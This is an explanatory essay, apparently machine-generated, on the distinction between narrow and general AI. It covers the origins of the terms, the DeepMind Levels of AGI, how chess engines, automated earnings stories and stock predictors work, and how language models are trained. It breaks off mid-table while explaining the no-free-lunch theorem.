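# Narrow and General Artificial Intelligence: The Distinction, and Whether Preparing for General Intelligence Competes with Addressing Present Systems

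## What "narrow" and "general" mean

Narrow artificial intelligence, also called specialised AI, is AI that people build or train for one task or domain and must rebuild or retrain for another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player, for example, cannot play draughts until someone changes it. A person who knows chess will usually learn draughts faster than someone who has never played a board game, because habits such as looking a few moves ahead carry over, which researchers call transfer.

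The standard example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody could have applied Deep Blue's skill to another kind of problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson, the IBM question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, had the same limitation. Using its technology in insurance or a call centre would have required people to reprogram much of it and score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this work to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

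People can easily overestimate how general such machines are, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for many other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of general intelligence in a person, but not in a program, which does not acquire the skill that way. Deep Blue played well because its engineers applied their own general intelligence to building it.

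### Where the terms came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted machines with the whole range of human intelligence. In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, which they described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). According to the textbook chapter *GPS*, the goal was a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it.

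The program split a goal into subgoals, and split those again, until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. In this way it solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and letter sums such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, deny that these were really general problems. They note that the program learned nothing and that its rigid method limited what it could take on. A person also had to write the "suitable description" first, which is often a large part of the work outside puzzle books. Most researchers later settled for programs that did one thing well.

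The distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI comes from philosophy and concerns whether a programmed computer has a mind, rather than the range of tasks it can do. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. He attacked only the strong view. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the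 man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still understand nothing.

The debate over Searle's Chinese room is about whether a program understands, not how many tasks it can perform. Searle's main example, a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a customer in a restaurant ate his hamburger. The program was narrow in the tasks it could perform, but according to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed that it literally understood the stories.

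The phrase "artificial general intelligence" seems to have begun in a 1997 paper about weapons, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned a conference on molecular nanotechnology that it and other new technologies could set off an arms race. The paper defines the term as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

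The phrase then came up a second time, apparently independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and wanted a less controversial title. He asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for that book, was already using the abbreviation "AGI" in August 2002 and described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything".

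Goertzel decided against "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea, because Searle had already given the term another meaning. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed an odd name for a machine as strong at chess as Deep Blue. Pennachin and Goertzel instead used "narrow AI" as the contrasting term, applying it to programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving or algebra, and so to the vast majority of the field. Some researchers resented this. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, describes "AGI" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* as a pejorative, because it divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those without one. She also notes that many supposedly narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

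### Breadth, level, autonomy and consciousness

People who talk about general intelligence often conflate four properties: breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do), performance (how well it does them), autonomy (how far it works without human direction) and consciousness (whether it has any experience or understanding of its own). Definitions of AGI differ in which of these they include. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted software that solves problems in many domains, controls itself and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Scientific American, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which covers breadth, performance and autonomy but not consciousness. People using different definitions can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

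In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed the Levels of AGI, a scheme that rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces its definitions, in which performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. The levels, from lowest to highest, are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel give the thresholds for general systems in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025): competent means the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, expert the 90th, virtuoso the 99th, and superhuman better than all humans.

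Under this scheme, a system can be outstanding but narrow. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as "virtuoso narrow AI", and Deep Blue beat the best human chess player but could do nothing else. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives examples outside games, including programs that generate images and programs that predict the structure of proteins. A system can also be broad but mediocre. In 2023 the DeepMind researchers classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" because it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Later models do much better on many of those tasks, so the grade is out of date, but the example still shows that a system can be worse than the relevant specialist at everything and far more general than Deep Blue.

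A system's breadth is the set of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance, so raising the target can only shrink that set or leave it unchanged. A language model might be general at the level of an unskilled adult but narrow at the level of the best 1% of professionals. Whether a system is general therefore depends on the target level, and some of the disagreement about current systems is probably disagreement about which level to use.

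Autonomy varies separately from both. A thermostat runs for years without anyone's attention but does only one simple task. A chatbot that answers questions about law, medicine and programming, and stops after each answer, is broad but has little autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the DeepMind scheme treats autonomy as a third axis, which describes how people and the system work together. The scheme does not require autonomy for generality.

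Consciousness is the easiest of the four to set aside in discussing what AI systems can do. If Searle is right, a computer could do every job people do without understanding any of them. Such a machine would still be AGI by Gubrud's definition, and its effects on employment or war would be the same as if it did understand.

### Two ways to define narrowness

Large language models are hard to classify under any definition, and a few terms help in discussing them. In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. A language model is trained on text, chiefly by predicting the next word or part of a word, and a large one has billions of adjustable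 numbers. Fine-tuning changes these numbers through further training on a smaller set of examples, whereas a prompt, the text a user gives the model, leaves them unchanged. A language model is general-purpose because people can put it to many uses without rebuilding it, but a general-purpose model may or may not be AGI.

A system can be defined as narrow if it does few kinds of task, but this definition works well only for extreme cases. Scientific American notes that the DeepMind proposal does not settle which tasks count or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the yes-or-no split and propose five levels of generality. Formal measures, such as the taxonomy of human cognitive abilities in Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), are attempts to settle which tasks count.

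The alternative is to ask who adapts the system when the task changes. Goertzel writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change of context. Adams and colleagues require an AGI to handle new tasks without being reprogrammed. The system may change a great deal as it learns, even in its structure, as long as it makes the changes itself.

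The two definitions can classify the same system in opposite ways. Suppose engineers put champion programs for a hundred games behind one menu. The package has a broader range than most human players. But it is as narrow as Deep Blue if the test is who does the adapting, because the engineers would have to do more work before it could play another game. The second definition seems closer to what people hope for or fear from AGI, since tasks that nobody anticipated keep arising.

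The ability to generalize is also harder to test. Developers can build in their own knowledge of the situations a system will face, so Chollet asks whether it can handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. He also grades generalization by how far it extends. A system that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs of a familiar kind shows local generalization, while one that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen shows broad generalization. Extreme generalization is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the human version of it.

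A large language model is plainly not narrow in the range of tasks it can do. In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) is sceptical of large models as a route to AGI but grants that one model can write poetry, summarise law, explain thermodynamics and debug code, often about as well as a competent generalist.

The answer is mixed if the test is who does the adapting. Kriuk argues that people still do much of it, since they choose the prompt, set up the fine-tuning, and decide which documents the model should look up. This seems too strong for prompts. Telling a new colleague what the job is does not make the colleague narrow, and a prompt changes neither the model's code nor its numerical weights, so doing a task from instructions alone meets the requirement that Adams and colleagues set. But if a firm has to fine-tune a model before it can do a job,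 engineers have done the adapting, much as they would have had to for Watson.

Chollet's stricter test is difficult to apply to language models because developers train them on so much text that nobody can easily tell whether a task is new to a model or a variant of something in its training data. Chollet warned that unlimited data lets experimenters "buy" skill in a way that hides how well a system generalizes.

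People are also an imperfect standard for generality. Pennachin and Goertzel concede that human intelligence is "not all that general" because much of it serves vision, movement and social life. They add that most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. In Scientific American, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, artificial or natural, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also says that humans are specialised. The term AGI is still useful, but "general" has to be read as "about as general as a person", not as "competent at every possible task".

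One question is whether narrow and general systems differ in kind, or whether Deep Blue and a language model are two points on one scale. Another is what the distinction implies for priorities, since preparing for general systems might draw attention, money and law-making away from the harm that existing systems already do.

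## How a chess engine, a news-writing program and a stock predictor work

Chess engines, news-writing programs and stock predictors are all narrow systems, but they work differently. A chess engine searches through future moves, a news-writing program fills in templates, and a stock predictor fits a formula to past data. General-purpose models, trained on text about almost everything, can now attempt all three jobs, which raises the question of how much a system still gains from being built for one of them.

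### Chess

A chess engine takes a position as input and returns a move. The position includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few details such as whether either side may still castle. To find a move, the engine builds a game tree, which starts from the current position and has a branch for every legal move. Each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. Programmers measure the depth of the tree in half-moves, so one move by White and one by Black count as two.

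An engine that could follow every branch to the end of the game would play perfectly, but the tree is far too big. The engine therefore stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a formula called the evaluation function. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest of the scores directly below it if it is the engine's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. This gives each available move a score, and the engine plays the move with the highest score.

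Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the evaluation function that chess engines traditionally use to score a position. Programmers list features of the position, such as the material on each side, the safety of the kings and the structure of the pawns. They give each feature φ a weight w, and the score is the weighted sum, v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … With the weights taught to beginners, 1 for a pawn and 5 for a rook, a player who has won a rook for two pawns scores +3. The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, for example when White's queen has just taken a knight and Black can take the queen. The engine therefore plays out pending captures before it scores the position.

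A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. A full search eight half-moves ahead, four for each side, reaches 35⁸ end positions, or about 2.25 trillion. A technique called alpha-beta pruning finds the same move while examining far fewer positions. Suppose the engine has established that move A leads at worst to an even game. It turns to move B and finds that the first reply it examines wins the engine's queen for nothing. Move B is now certain to be worse than move A, whatever the other 34 replies lead to, so the engine can skip them.

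How much this saves depends on the order in which the engine examines moves. One good reply is enough to refute a bad move, so an engine that always tried the best move first would need to examine all 35 branches only at every other level. The number of end positions would fall to 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. With the worst possible ordering, pruning saves nothing. Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, so engines use rules of thumb, such as trying captures first.

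IBM's Deep Blue combined this design with a great deal of hardware. The version that beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 had 480 custom chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, according to *Deep Blue*, a paper by three of its builders (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). At that speed, searching the full eight-half-move tree would take about five hours, and searching the perfectly pruned one about a fortieth of a second.

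Deep Blue typically searched every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves in three minutes. Without pruning, that would have taken around 850 years. With perfect pruning, it would have had to examine about 3.7 billion end positions, and Deep Blue had time for roughly 23 billion. It used the rest because its move ordering was imperfect and because it followed checks, threats and forced replies much further than 12 half-moves. Campbell and colleagues estimate that following these deeper lines reduced its search depth everywhere else by about two half-moves.

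The evaluation function had more than 8,000 features, all chosen by people. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent the great majority of the time before the rematch on the evaluation. Some new features addressed particular problems in the 1996 games, and others came out of test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. This clearly illustrates Chollet's point that the general intelligence behind Deep Blue's play belonged to its engineers.

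The program could also fail in ways that had little to do with chess. In the first game of 1997 it made a strange sacrifice, and Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened. *Thinking Machines*, a history of AI in the magazine Distillations, reports Campbell's later explanation that the move was random, produced by a safeguard the developers had installed to keep the machine playing if it could not settle on a best move.

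In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero replaced the handwritten evaluation with a learned one. It uses a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero runs down the tree many times rather than searching every line to a fixed depth. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have scored well so far, or that it has seldom tried, and then chooses a move based on how often it tried each one.

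The network starts with random settings and the rules of the game, and AlphaZero generates its own training data by playing against itself. At the end of each game the true result z is known, and training adjusts the network's numbers θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the result badly. The second is large when its move probabilities p differ from π, the proportions in which the search chose each move. The third discourages extreme settings. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so each round of training pulls the network towards slightly better play.

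AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time, after four hours of training, though this used 5,000 specialised Google chips playing games in parallel. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. It searched 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but more than made up for this by evaluating positions more accurately.

The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which makes the method much broader than Deep Blue's. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and people supplied the rules and board representation each time. The chess network was as narrow as Deep Blue, although DeepMind's procedure for producing such networks was more general.

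Stockfish has since combined the two approaches. In August 2020 its developers added a neural network that scores positions inside an alpha-beta search, and in 2024 Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation. The developers describe Stockfish 18, from January 2026, as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. On the best machines it can search more than 500 million positions a second. They trained the network in Stockfish 19, released later that year, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a version of Leela, an open-source engine in the AlphaZero tradition.

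An engine like this still has weaknesses within chess. If the search stops just before a disaster, the disaster does not affect the score. Engines have also had trouble evaluating fortresses, positions in which a player far behind in material has a defence the opponent cannot break. The notes for version 18 list fortress evaluation among the improvements.

The best recent comparison with general-purpose models is *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The researchers had each model play 32 games against eight engine opponents of known strength and calculated its Elo rating. A player rated 400 above an opponent should score about 91% of the available game points. The ratings follow the scale of Lichess, a chess website where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. QUEEN,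 a much smaller language model that the researchers had joined to Leela's network and trained on chess, reached 2697.

Both general models are therefore better than most chess players but much weaker than a grandmaster, and weaker still than Stockfish. On ordinary positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice was a serious mistake about 13% of the time, which would mean about five in a 40-move game. A game with this model often cost more than $15, while Stockfish is free and runs on a laptop.

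The gap has narrowed quickly. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against an engine and rated the strongest, OpenAI's o3, at about 758. That rating is on a different scale from Bhaskar and colleagues' ratings, and the choice of scale can change a model's rating substantially. A leaderboard listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869, more than 300 points below its rating from Bhaskar and colleagues. Even so, the difference in scale alone is unlikely to explain a rise of well over a thousand points. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the newest general models, so the present gap may be smaller than their figures suggest.

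The general models did better at explaining. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly in its explanations, against 2.76 for QUEEN. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, which is a reason to discount its own score, but it rated Gemini above QUEEN too, at 3.30. Stockfish doesn't explain its moves in words.

### News writing

In June 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, announced that it would start using software to write its short reports on company earnings. Its journalists had been producing about 300 of these a quarter, and AP's managing editor expected the software to produce up to 4,400 (Poynter, 2014). By early 2015 it was producing more than 3,000 a quarter, according to White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Nextgov reported in *The AP's Newest Business Reporter Is an Algorithm* (2014) that each report was 150 to 300 words long.

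News-writing programs turn data into text, and people do a lot of the work before the program starts. According to an account relayed in *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015), analysts at Zacks Investment Research went through regulatory filings, share prices and press releases, and built a feed of the numbers AP had asked for. Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights, then assembled the story using rules that AP's editors had helped to set.

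An invented company, Halden Tools, shows how such rules work. Its entry in the feed for the second quarter might hold these figures:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Profit | $12.6 million |
| Profit a year earlier | $10.5 million |
| Earnings per share | $0.42 |
| Analysts' forecast of earnings per share | $0.38 |
| Revenue | $210 million |
| Analysts' forecast of revenue | $214 million |

The program first calculates that profit rose by 20%, earnings per share were above their forecast, and revenue was below its forecast. One rule selects "rose" or "fell" according to the sign of the change in profit. Other rules select "beat", "matched" or "fell short of" for each forecast, and a further rule joins those two results with "but" because one is above forecast and the other below. The program then produces something like: "Halden Tools reported a second-quarter profit of $12.6 million, up 20%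 from a year earlier. Earnings of 42 cents a share beat analysts' forecasts, but revenue of $210 million fell short."

Suppose someone types 126 instead of 12.6. The program reports a profit of $126 million, up 1,100%, as it would any other figure. A business reporter would probably question that number, because a toolmaker's profit does not grow twelvefold in a year without a reason. The program has no information about what profits are plausible for a toolmaker. Its designers can add a check that divides profit by earnings per share, which should give the number of shares. Here it gives 300 million, when the company has 30 million. But the designers have to think of each check in advance, and a check can only compare one number with another. If Halden has inflated its revenue and the rest of its accounts agree, every check passes. The false accounts might fool a reporter too, but a reporter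 can also call a former employee and ask about them.

The other kind of failure is an omission. Suppose Halden's finance director resigned that morning and the auditor refused to sign the accounts. Either fact would be the headline, but the feed has no field for resignations or auditors, so the story is still about 42 cents a share. Designers can add fields to the feed. After the launch, Automated Insights added descriptions of each business and the companies' own forecasts, according to its *Automation Helps AP Publish 10 Times More Earnings Stories* (2015). But each addition covers something an editor had already thought to ask for. AP planned for this limit by having its journalists concentrate on what the numbers meant and what executives said in calls with investors.

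Within those limits the method seems to have worked well. Poynter (2014) reported that AP staff were still checking the first stories when they appeared in July 2014. In White's announcement for AP, reprinted in Talking Biz News, the editor overseeing the project said that testing had found a fair number of errors but that mistakes had since become rare. Automated Insights said the stories had far fewer errors than stories written by people. The company was selling the product, but the claim is plausible for text that is mostly copied figures.

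In 2025 and 2026, newsrooms also used language models, mostly for tasks such as summarising, translating and suggesting headlines, and an editor usually checked the result. A language model could write the Halden story without a template, and could also report the auditor's refusal if somebody gave it the press release. But it might state a figure that is in neither the feed nor the release, whereas a template prints exactly what is in the field.

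There is much less evidence than in chess about whether the template program or the language model does the job better, partly because news stories have no equivalent of an Elo rating. For thousands of nearly identical reports a quarter, the template program is likely to remain the safer choice, because predictable errors probably matter more than flexible prose. For a story whose important facts come as text, the language model has the clear advantage, since the template program cannot use them.

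### Stock prediction

A stock predictor works from a table with one row for each company in each month. The columns, called features, hold facts that investors knew at the time, such as the company's size, its share price relative to the value of its assets, and how the shares did over the past year. The program forecasts the return, which is the percentage gain or loss on the shares over the following month. Training adjusts a formula until its forecasts fit past returns as closely as possible.

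Fitting the past is easy, so researchers judge a predictor on months that it did not see in training. Their usual measure is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors of a simple benchmark)

A perfect forecaster scores 100%, one that matches the benchmark scores zero, and one that does worse gets a negative score. The benchmark can be as crude as forecasting a return of zero for every stock in every month.

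The best-known study of machine learning on this problem is *Empirical Asset Pricing in Machine Learning*, by Gu, Kelly and Xiu. It used American share data from 1957 to 2016, kept the last 30 years for testing, and compared several ways of building the formula. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, a summary of the study from the investment firm Mirova, gives the main results. An ordinary linear formula with more than 900 predictors had an R² below zero. Penalising large weights, or combining the predictors into a few, raised the monthly R² to about 0.26%. Decision trees and neural networks reached about 0.33% to 0.40%. Unlike the linear formula, they can represent interactions, such as a signal that matters for small companies but not large ones.

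An R² of 0.4% means that more than 99% of the variation in returns remains unexplained, but such a forecast can still be worth paying for if it is used for many trades. On reasonable assumptions, it corresponds to getting the direction right about 52% of the time. A gambler who made 1,000 independent even-money bets at those odds would expect to win about 520 and would finish ahead nearly nine times in ten. A fund that trades thousands of stocks every month has a similar advantage, but a weaker one, because stocks tend to rise and fall together and every trade costs money.

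Gu, Kelly and Xiu measured the benefit with the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return above that of a safe asset by how much its return fluctuates. Holding the S&P 500 index of large American companies throughout gave a ratio of 0.51, and moving in and out of it according to a neural network's forecasts gave 0.77. A third strategy, with a ratio of 1.35, bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If returns followed a bell curve, an investor with a ratio of 0.51 would do worse than the safe asset in about three years out of ten, and one with 1.35 in about one year out of eleven. These returns were simulated on historical data, not earned by a fund.

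Real results tend to be worse. The simplest reason is overfitting, in which a formula picks up accidents of the training data. Among 900 worthless predictors, about 45 will pass a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the linear formula's R² was negative because it relied on too many of them. Conditions also change, so a relationship that held when interest rates were high, or when trading was slow and expensive, may later disappear without any warning in the old data.

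A strong chess move remains strong after everyone has learned it, but a successful stock-market signal attracts traders whose trades make it less useful. If a signal shows that a share trading at $100 will reach $102 next month, traders who see it buy now, which raises the price to $102 today and eliminates next month's gain.

Shared signals can also cause more sudden losses. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of funds that used quantitative models to buy some shares and short others had unprecedented losses, although their models were supposed to have little exposure to the market as a whole. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that one large fund or trading desk had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because a lender had demanded more collateral. Its selling lowered the prices of the shares it owned, and buying back the shares it had shorted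 raised theirs. Other funds with similar models held similar positions, so they lost money on both sides, and some had to sell too.

Khandani and Lo inferred this from hedge-fund data and simulations of a typical strategy, without access to the funds' own books. In their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they used records of individual trades to trace a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August that ended at 1 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also pulled back, which removed a cushion against further price moves. Khandani and Lo also found signs that funds had begun selling in July and continued until the end of the year.

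The details are uncertain, but the account describes a weakness that testing on past data would probably miss. Each fund could check how its model would have performed historically, but the model's inputs did not include how many competitors had reached the same positions.

Comparing a general-purpose model with a specialised predictor is harder in stock prediction than in chess. A language model trained on text up to 2025 has read about the pandemic crash of 2020 and which companies recovered, so its "forecasts" for 2020 are partly memory. A fair test can only use returns from after its training data ends. Distinguishing a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.77 from luck, at the usual standard of two standard errors, requires about seven years of returns. No model released in 2025 or 2026 has a record nearly that long, so claims that one of them beats the specialised predictors at forecasting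 returns deserve little weight so far. Using a language model to turn news and company filings into extra columns for the specialised predictor's table is more modest and easier to defend.

### What the designers decided in advance

In all three systems, people fixed the goal, the inputs and the measure of success before the program ran. This works best in chess, where the measure and the goal are the same. The rules determine who has won, and a position contains nearly everything relevant to that. The other two programs can do well on the measure without meeting the goal. An earnings story can match every figure in its data feed but omit what was newsworthy, and a stock predictor can have a good R² on 30 years of data but lose money the following week.

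When one of these choices turned out to be wrong, the program could not revise it. Deep Blue's team rewrote its evaluation function after the 1996 defeat, and AP's editors worked with their suppliers to correct errors found in testing. At a quantitative fund, somebody has to decide when to stop trusting the model. AlphaZero needed much less of this help because it worked out its own evaluation, but the rules of chess had already set its goal.

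## How one system learns many tasks, and the case for specialising

People also set a language model a narrow goal in advance, which is to predict the next piece of a text. The model's breadth comes from its training text, which includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code in many languages. A program cannot predict all of that well without learning a good deal about the subjects it covers.

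### From predicting text to doing tasks

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The first stage of training, called pretraining, compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its error is −log₂ p bits. The error is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and about ten bits for 1/1,000. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce this error over trillions of tokens.

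This one measure of error covers every kind of text. Suppose the training data include a web page with a paragraph in French followed by the same paragraph in English. A model that can process only English can predict the second paragraph moderately well, but one that can also extract the meaning of the French can predict it much better. Training therefore pushes the weights towards translation, although nobody set translation as a task. Likewise, a model that can do arithmetic can better predict the last line of a worked sum.

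The model processes all this text with the same weights. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates that list using information from the tokens before it. The number of weights is limited, so it is usually more efficient to learn a useful pattern once than to learn it separately for every subject. Keeping track of which brackets are still open, for instance, helps with Python, algebra and legal citations. These shared representations are probably the main reason training on one kind of text improves performance on another. But if two tasks pull the same weights in opposite directions, getting better at one makes the model worse at the other, which researchers call negative transfer.

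A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than following instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Users can get around this by writing a prompt that the answer would naturally continue. If a prompt contains "3 March 2019 → 2019-03-03" and "17 June 2021 → 2021-06-17", and then "5 May 2020 →", the most likely continuation is the third date in the new format. The model does this without any change to its weights. Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good answers, so that it can follow a plain request without examples.

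The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training favours the ones that succeed. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for programming. At each step the model writes 16 programs for each of 64 problems, and a computer runs them all. A program that earns full marks gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

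This method needs an easy and reliable way to check answers, which exists for programming and mathematics but mostly not for legal advice or management decisions. Where it works, the gains can be large. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rating of 808 on the programming contest site Codeforces, better than 11% of competitors. OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, reached 1673, better than 89%.

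OpenAI also trained o1 to write and run code while working on a problem. Its successor, o3, often checked a program for mistakes by writing a second one that was slow but simple and comparing their outputs. According to OpenAI, o3 learned this method in training, without engineers programming it in.

Tools also weaken an objection to calling such models general. Kriuk argues that a large language model faced with a problem better suited to a decision tree does not become one, and remains as structurally rigid as older narrow systems. This is true of the model's weights, but a model that can run code can fit a decision tree to the data and use the result, as a human statistician would.

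The breadth of these models' training data makes it hard to measure how far skills transfer. OpenAI tested its reasoning models on 65 multi-file programming projects without sample tests, which are closer to ordinary software work than contest problems are. An early version of o1 improved on GPT-4o's first-attempt success rate by about 10%, and the full version added about 3% more, solving 64% of the projects. This is some evidence that skills transfer from puzzle-like problems to practical ones. However, the two kinds of problem are similar, since both are programming, and the comparison does not separate the effect of contest problems from that of the other changes between the models.

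### What engineers still do, and what stays fixed after release

Engineers choose the training text, the structure of the network, the rewards and the tools. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves more than fifty such choices, including how fast the weights should change and when to stop training. Engineers make most of these choices only once for each general-purpose model, whereas Watson needed new work for each new use.

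When prompting is not enough, much of the engineering it avoids becomes necessary again. Ficek and colleagues wanted to specialise Nvidia's general-purpose Nemotron models for programming contests. They assembled 22,000 problems, each with tests that could check a solution automatically, and discarded those whose known solutions failed the tests. They then had another general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions for the smaller Nemotron model to imitate. AI agents collected the problems and their test data, but people designed the process and decided what counted as success.

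Most current models do not keep learning after release, in the sense that their weights no longer change. A model can use what the user tells it during a conversation, but it has no access to that conversation in the next one unless software saves notes and adds them to the prompt. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that learn from feedback during use while their weights stay frozen.

One practical reason for freezing a model's weights is that changing them puts its earlier evaluations and any approval in doubt. By the time a model is in use, it has a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, and perhaps an outside approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this "loss of certification", rather than computing time, is the main drawback of updating a model in use.

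Some companies retrain models regularly instead. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an American start-up, collects data on how a customer's model performs at work and uses it to retrain the model automatically. The founders say people keep control of the process.

Researchers have also begun to let models edit their own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a team led from the University of Illinois gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and to graded practice problems in mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the result yet. It is an early sign that models can learn after release, but it falls far short of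 how a new employee improves over a year.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen. For yes-or-no questions, that average is one half, the same as tossing a coin. This result seems to rule out any learner that is good at everything.

A case with three inputs, A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. Each input is labelled "yes" or "no", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. A learner is given the labels of A and B and must predict the label of C. The table compares a learner that predicts the same label as B with one that always predicts the opposite of B's label.

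| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (unseen) | Copies B | Opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
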